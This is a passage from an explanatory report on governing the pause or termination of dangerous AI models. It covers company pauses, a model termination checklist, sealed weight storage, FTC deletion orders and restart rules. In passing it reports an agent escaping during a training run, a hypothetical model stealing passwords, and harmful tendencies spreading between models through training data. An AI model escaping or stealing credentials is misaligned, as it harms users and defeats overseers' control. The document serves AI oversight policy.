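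Governments have tried to stop work from outside the companies. The federal order of June 2026 required Anthropic to shut down its Mythos and Fable 5 models, but by November the company was reporting on a newer Mythos model, so the order did not end that line of models. The Korea Times reports that Florida, which is suing OpenAI, has asked for a preliminary injunction to stop the company from developing new models without additional safeguards. If a court granted the injunction, OpenAI could resume development once it had the safeguards, so this would also be a suspension.

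Neither company has publicly ended a whole line of research after an incident. OpenAI still trains agents to work for long periods with tools, and both companies still train models with advanced hacking abilities. Their chief executives have not promised to stop this work. The Free Press Journal's *'We Are Unapologetically On Team Humanity'* quotes Sam Altman as writing, "When we talk about 'pacing', we do not mean 'stopping'." Amodei also calls for slowing down but rejects a general halt.

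OpenAI wrote on 30 November that it "would rather never build superintelligence" than build it in a way that surrenders human control of the future. A board cannot tell from this statement, or from Amodei's promise to stop, what evidence would be enough to end a particular project.

### What the stops cost

The developers gave up things they valued. According to Business Today's *Sam Altman warns of AI takeover*, OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, said the company had paused 25% of its production engineering projects so that engineers could work on security. In September, OpenAI also stopped far more than the run in which the agent had escaped. Anthropic delayed a model less than two weeks after its shares began trading, when new investors were watching closely.

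If the leading American developers are typically three months apart, in line with Amodei's estimate, an 11-day pause uses up roughly 12% of that lead and a six-week delay nearly half. The September pause probably set OpenAI back by less than the full 11 days, because engineers could use the time for work they would have had to do later. Anthropic's delay looks like a large setback even after a similar allowance.

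But the companies also stopped only what they could do without. OpenAI began releasing Astra 16 days after announcing the August pause, and customers who didn't have GPT-6.1 Astra could use the earlier version. The only model OpenAI gave up for good was an internal research model, which it planned from the start to replace. Anthropic itself chose the length of its delay and the standard for ending it.

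The timing of some announcements also helped the companies. OpenAI confirmed the decision on GPT-6.1 Astra the day before AI executives met President Trump at the White House, when looking careful was useful. But the *Wall Street Journal* reported the decision first, so OpenAI may not have chosen the date.

These readings are compatible. The pauses were expensive enough to show that safety staff can delay valuable work, but they all left the company able to build a similar product later. So they are much better evidence that a developer will accept suspending a project than that it will accept ending one for good.

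Anthropic's delay may soon provide a harder test. Amodei has said the company will extend it if safety and security have not improved enough by January. If a rival releases a better model in the meantime, each further week of waiting will hurt Anthropic more than each of the first six did.

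## Making a termination last

When OpenAI promised in September 2026 never to resume training one of its research models, it left open what would happen to the model's weights, training tasks and scoring software, which anyone could use to restart the work. A project can also restart through another model that learned from its outputs, or through a team that keeps its computers and old plans. A board that wants a termination to last has to cover all of these in its order.

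### What the order should contain

Suppose the board decides to end Heron, the imaginary model that stole passwords. The order should first state what it covers, such as Heron, every saved copy of it, and any future model trained with the same scoring. It should then name one person responsible for each item and require someone outside the project to check the work.

| Item | What the order requires | Owner | Check |
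|---|---|---|---|
| Weights | Delete or seal every copy, including backups and partners' copies | Head of security | An outside assessor compares the list of copies with storage and transfer logs |
| Training data and environments | Withdraw the tasks and scoring that rewarded theft | Head of training | The assessor searches the settings of new runs for them |
| Code | Archive Heron's own code and leave shared tools in use | Head of engineering | The board sees who has opened the archive |
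| Derived models | List every model that learned from Heron and test each for the same fault | Head of research | The assessor repeats a sample of the tests |
| Computing budget | Cancel Heron's share | Chief financial officer | Auditors match large computing jobs to approved projects |
| Staff | Move everyone to a named project and protect their pay | Head of personnel | The board asks them six months later what they are working on |
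| Evidence | Keep the logs and findings where managers can't alter them | Board secretary | The assessor reproduces one finding from the archive |
| Restart | State who may reopen the case and on what evidence | Board | The board publishes the rule with the order |

The list of copies is the hardest part to get right because training software saves the weights at regular intervals, engineers make compressed versions that run faster, and storage systems back everything up automatically. Someone may also have renamed a copy, so the assessor should look for any large file or transfer that nobody can explain.

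Derived models need testing even when the developer has a good reason to keep them. OpenAI kept the base model of GPT-6.1 Astra after cancelling the release, which is reasonable if the fault arose later in training. But faults can spread in ways that are hard to see. In *Subliminal Learning* (2025), Cloud, Le and colleagues made a model favour owls and had it write sequences of numbers, then trained another copy of the original model on those numbers. That copy named the owl as its favourite animal more than 60% of the time, up from 12%. Harmful tendencies spread in the same way, even after the researchers had filtered the data. The effect disappeared when the two models were built on different base models, so Egret would be most at risk if the developer built it from the same pretrained model as Heron.

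### Deletion, sealed storage or research use

Deleting every copy of a model's weights prevents later theft or reuse. Anthropic has cited RAND's finding that developers can't yet protect weights against the most capable state hackers. Reuse by the developer's own staff may be a more common danger than theft. Two years after the termination order, an engineer with a deadline may find that the stored model is the best starting point for a new product, and a manager who joined later may not know why it is in storage.

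A developer can make deletion more reliable by encrypting the weights from the beginning. Destroying the key then makes every encrypted copy unreadable, including forgotten backups. Any copy saved without encryption remains readable.

The best reason to keep the weights is that investigators may need them. If Egret starts stealing passwords too, they will want to compare the two models. A developer facing a lawsuit, as OpenAI is in California, may also have a legal duty to preserve evidence. Safety researchers could use Heron to check whether their monitoring tools detect a model that really did misbehave, which is a better test than using one deliberately trained to misbehave.

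In *Commitments on Model Deprecation and Preservation*, Anthropic promises to keep the weights of every publicly released model, and of every model in significant internal use from then on, for at least as long as the company exists. It says it wants to avoid "irreversibly closing any doors". Anthropic's *Model deprecations* notes that researchers lose access to retired models for continuing and comparative studies. According to Anthropic's *An update on our model deprecation commitments for Claude Opus 3* (2026), retirement also carries potential risks to safety and to the models' welfare.

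The promise would not protect Heron, which never got beyond training. But if a board at Anthropic wanted to delete a dangerous model that employees had used widely, it would have to break a public commitment. The company's 2025 safety policy, however, named deletion as a last resort for a model it could not secure. The promise also depends on Anthropic's survival. Zvi, in *Anthropic Commits To Model Weight Preservation*, suggests that the company arrange for someone else to take over the weights if it closes. A termination order needs the same provision, because a bankrupt developer's creditors might otherwise sell a sealed model.

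Sealed storage is a compromise between deletion and research use. The developer encrypts the weights and divides the key among several people, so that no one can open them alone. The cryptographer Adi Shamir published a way to do this in 1979. In its simplest form, the key is the height at which a straight line crosses the vertical axis of a graph, and each holder knows one other point on the line. Any two holders can draw the line and find the key, but a single holder can't rule out any possible key. Using a parabola instead of a line raises the number of holders needed to three.

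Suppose five people hold parts of Heron's key and any three can open it. If each independently has a 10% chance of wrongly giving up their part, the chance that at least three do so is about 0.9%. If each also has an independent 10% chance of mislaying their part, the chance of losing the key is the same, because that too would take at least three people. But five employees of the same company are not independent, since one chief executive could pressure them all. At least three should therefore work elsewhere.

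Smallpox shows how storage can go wrong. After the World Health Organization declared the disease eradicated in 1980, laboratories destroyed their stocks of the virus or sent them to one of two approved sites, in the United States and Russia. Governments set a 1999 deadline for destroying the rest, then repeatedly postponed it, partly to allow research on vaccines and drugs. In 2014, staff found forgotten vials in a storage room on a US government campus in Maryland, and some of the virus was still alive.

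A board should therefore set a date on which the developer destroys the key unless the board votes to keep it. It could seal Heron for two years, in case investigators or courts need it, and allow research only on isolated computers and only to answer a stated question. If the developer can't show that its storage is secure, the board should have the weights deleted as soon as the law allows, because the risk of theft then outweighs the option value of keeping them, as in the Egret example.

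### Orders to destroy models

The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces consumer protection law, has already made companies destroy models. Mintz (2024), a law firm, traces the remedy to a 2019 case in which the FTC required Cambridge Analytica, a political consultancy, to delete algorithms derived from illegally collected Facebook data. Lawyers call this algorithmic disgorgement, because the company gives up both the data and what it made from the data.

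The best-known case is that of Everalbum, which ran a photo-storage app called Ever. The FTC accused the company of misleading customers while using their pictures to develop face recognition. Haislmaier and Sudentas (2021) thought the settlement was the first to require the deletion of intellectual property that a company had developed from such data. The FTC's *Agreement Containing Consent Order* has several terms that a review board could copy:

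- It covers any model that Everalbum developed "in whole or in part" with the users' biometric data, so the company could not keep a model by mixing in other data.
- The company had 90 days to destroy the models and confirm this in a statement sworn under penalty of perjury.
- It could keep material that the law required it to preserve, but had to describe what it kept and why, then delete it within 30 days of the duty ending.
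- The order binds any company that takes over the business and lasts 20 years.
- For ten years, new directors and relevant managers must receive a copy before they start work.

There is little public evidence of compliance. Companies' compliance reports had usually been available only through freedom-of-information requests, but World Privacy Forum's *FTC agrees to make compliance report public in face recognition-related case* describes how the group persuaded the FTC to publish this one. In the report, dated May 2022, Paravision (Everalbum's new name) covers the deletion in one sentence, reporting that it submitted the required statements on time. The FTC could demand records, interview willing employees and pose as a customer, but the order did not require an independent expert to search the company's computers. Executives would risk prosecution if they lied under oath, which is a deterrent,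 but an honest executive could still overlook a copy.

Everalbum also had little reason to resist by then. It had closed the Ever app in September 2020, and Biometric Update's *FTC to publish compliance report on biometric privacy settlement with Paravision* reports that the company said it had deleted the data and algorithms before the order became final.

In March 2022, a federal court approved a similar order against WW International, formerly Weight Watchers, and its subsidiary Kurbo, which ran a weight-loss app for children. The FTC said the companies had to destroy any work product that used data illegally collected from children. *FTC Takes Action Against Company for Collecting Children's Personal Information* (2022) quotes the terms, which again set a 90-day deadline and required a sworn statement.

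The case of the American pharmacy chain Rite Aid is closer to an AI safety decision because it concerned harm that the system had caused. The FTC alleged that the chain's face recognition had falsely identified customers as shoplifters, leading employees to follow, search and publicly accuse people. The order proposed in December 2023 barred Rite Aid from using face recognition for surveillance for five years. It also required the company to delete the images and any algorithms developed from them, and its chief executive to certify compliance every year. HIPAA Journal reports that the company had 45 days to delete the images and 60 days to find everyone else who had received them and tell them to do the same. Because the ban would expire, the FTC terminated the models but only suspended the practice, in the terms used here.

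South Korea's privacy regulator, the PIPC, has used the remedy too. IAPP's *South Korea's PIPC flexes its muscles* reports that in January 2025 the PIPC ordered the payment company Alipay to erase a model built from the data of 40 million users of Kakao Pay, a Korean payment service. The PIPC found that Alipay had received the data every day and kept updating the model with it, so going back to a slightly older version would not have solved the problem.

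In the United States, the FTC may be losing interest in deletion orders. *US FTC could be headed away from data-deletion remedies* (Hughes and Whitford, 2026) reports that Commissioner Mark Meador described deletion as one of "the more extreme measures", though he did not rule it out. On the same day, the FTC announced a settlement with the dating site OkCupid, which had given nearly three million users' photos to the AI company Clarifai in 2014. The settlement did not require deletion. According to The Next Web's *Clarifai says it deleted 3 million OkCupid user photos* (2026), Clarifai certified to the FTC in April that it had deleted the photos, and told a congresswoman's office that it had also deleted the models trained on them. Clarifai had held the photos for about 12 years by then, and nobody outside the company knows whether models derived from the deleted models still exist elsewhere.

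These cases show that an authority can order a company to destroy a model and that companies will swear they have complied. None involved a frontier developer's main product. A company with tens of billions of dollars at stake would probably contest such an order in court, a right Everalbum gave up.

### How long the knowledge lasts

Paravision stayed in the face recognition business after deleting its models. In the same compliance report, it described its technology as among the highest-ranked in the world and said it had trained the products it was selling on other images. This was legal because the FTC had objected to how the company obtained its data and had not banned it from face recognition. But a board that deletes a model because what it can do is dangerous has to consider how easily the same people could build another.

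In *Tacit Knowledge, Weapons Design, and the Uninvention of Nuclear Weapons* (1995), Donald MacKenzie and Graham Spinardi studied how knowledge of weapons design survives. Tacit knowledge is what people know how to do but have not written down, and perhaps can't. The weapons designers they interviewed described relying on judgement that newcomers acquired by working beside experienced colleagues. If design work stopped and the last designers retired without training anyone, a country would have to reinvent part of the craft, even if it still had the documents.

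They also looked at the countries that copied the first bombs. The Los Alamos laboratory took a little over two years from its opening in 1943 to the first nuclear test. The Soviet Union had a detailed description of the American plutonium bomb from the spy Klaus Fuchs, yet tested its own copy only in 1949, four years after the war. British scientists had worked at Los Alamos, but Britain still took more than five years to test a bomb after deciding in 1947 to build one. Shortages of uranium and plutonium caused some of the delay, so these figures exaggerate the effect of tacit knowledge.

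A later case supports the argument better. In the 2000s, the United States tried to resume making Fogbank, a classified material used in some of its warheads. Congress's auditors reported in 2009 that the government had kept few records of the process and that almost everyone who understood it had retired or left. Engineers eventually discovered that the material had depended on an impurity in one of the original ingredients. The people who first made it had not known this, so they could not have recorded it.

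Much less of this applies to AI. A training run leaves behind code, settings and a record of what happened, all of which a new team can copy exactly. In this respect AI resembles modern virology more than bomb-making. In 2018, Noyce, Lederman and Evans reported rebuilding horsepox, a relative of smallpox, from pieces of DNA they had ordered by post. They were expert virologists, but they did not need a sample of the virus.

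AI researchers have tacit knowledge, such as how to tell a harmless irregularity in a training run from an early sign of failure, and old code stops working as chips and software tools change. But MacKenzie and Spinardi's argument depends on everyone giving up the work. When one AI project ends, its staff keep practising the same skills on the next one, or take them to a rival. Even if they all left the field, AI models, which now do a growing share of the research, could supply some of the missing skill.

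Repeating the work also gets cheaper, so deletion delays a determined developer by less each year. Anson Ho and colleagues estimated in *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models* (2024) that between 2012 and 2023, better methods halved the computing needed for a given level of performance about every eight months (the true figure could be anywhere from five to 14). At that rate, a model that took $80 million of computing to train would take about $10 million two years later.

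### Who may reopen the case

A termination order should allow for the possibility that the board was wrong. Acquittals pose a similar problem because they need to be final but are sometimes mistaken. In England and Wales, the Criminal Justice Act 2003 lets prosecutors retry a person acquitted of certain serious crimes if there is "new and compelling evidence". The director of public prosecutions must consent, the Court of Appeal must agree, and prosecutors may apply only once. The court also considers whether the authorities would have found the evidence earlier with proper care.

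A board could adopt a similar rule for Heron:

1. Anyone may ask to reopen the case, but only with evidence that the board did not have when it ended the project.
2. The evidence must answer the reasons given in the order. A demonstration that copies of Heron no longer steal under the conditions that once made them steal would qualify. A better offer from a customer would not.
3. An assessor whom the applicants did not choose repeats the most important test.
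4. The people who vote own no shares in the company, had no part in approving Heron and would not work on it. The project's former managers may give evidence.
5. A restart needs two-thirds of the votes.
6. The board publishes its reasons at least 90 days before work begins.

Restarting a project needs a larger majority than ending one because a mistaken restart is the costlier error.

People who would gain from a restart are likely to overrate new evidence for it. Axon, for example, decided for itself that face recognition had improved enough to test on police cameras again, after most of its outside advisers had left. People who want a restart can also choose when to request one and keep asking until a review wrongly approves it, much as a developer can repeat a safety test until an unsafe model passes. Requiring new evidence for each request makes it harder to succeed through persistence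 alone.

### Binding later boards

One objection is that no board can bind its successors. The people who can end a project today can usually be replaced by people who can restart it, and the new people can repeal the restart rule first.

Even a legal order can be undone. In 2024, the FTC issued a final order against Rytr, which sells an AI writing assistant. Bloomberg Law's *FTC Vacates Order Limiting AI Tool for Holding Back Innovation* (2025) describes the order as banning services that probably helped people write false product reviews. The Trump administration's AI Action Plan later told the FTC to review its final orders and, where appropriate, seek to change or drop any that "unduly burden AI innovation", as quoted in Holland & Knight's *A Look At The FTC's Current Approach To AI Regulation*. The FTC set the Rytr order aside on 22 December 2025. Inside Privacy's *FTC Sets Aside Rytr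 Final Order* reports that the commission now found that the facts alleged did not amount to a violation of the law and that the order did not benefit consumers.

The objection is correct if permanent means impossible to reverse. But a termination can last if the people in charge would lose more than they gain by reversing it, and if they can't reverse it in secret. The FTC had to reverse its order openly and give reasons that critics could dispute, whereas a company doesn't have to tell anyone when it takes a model out of storage.

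Suppose new managers would gain $30 million from finishing Heron. The table compares a project that its developer merely stopped with one that a board closed thoroughly. In the second case, the company has also agreed with a regulator to pay $20 million if it restarts the project without following the rule. Outsiders have an 80% chance of finding out, so the expected penalty is $16 million.

| Cost of an unauthorised restart | Project merely stopped | Project closed thoroughly | Closed thoroughly, two years later |
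|---|---|---|---|
| Training the model again | $0 | $12 million | $1.5 million |
| Rebuilding the environments and the team | $1 million | $4 million | $4 million |
| Expected penalty | $0 | $16 million | $16 million |
| Total | $1 million | $32 million | $21.5 million |

Thorough closure makes a restart unprofitable at first. After two years, if Ho and colleagues' estimate still holds, training costs will have fallen enough for the managers to gain by restarting, unless Heron's value has also dropped below $21.5 million. It may well have, because better models will have appeared. But a whole line of research could become more valuable with time, so a board that ends one should rely less on deletion and more on penalties and outside monitoring, which don't weaken as computing gets cheaper. In this example, raising the penalty to $32 million would bring the total after two years to $31.1 million.

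The company's board can't create such a penalty by passing a resolution, because the next board could cancel it. The board needs an agreement with an outside party who must consent to any change. OpenAI's memorandum with California's attorney general works this way. A developer could make a similar agreement about a single project with a regulator, an insurer or a large customer.

Penalizing every restart would also make mistaken terminations, such as the probable one at Brookhaven, harder to correct. The penalty for Heron should therefore apply only to a restart that bypasses the rule, so that managers with good new evidence lose nothing by presenting it.
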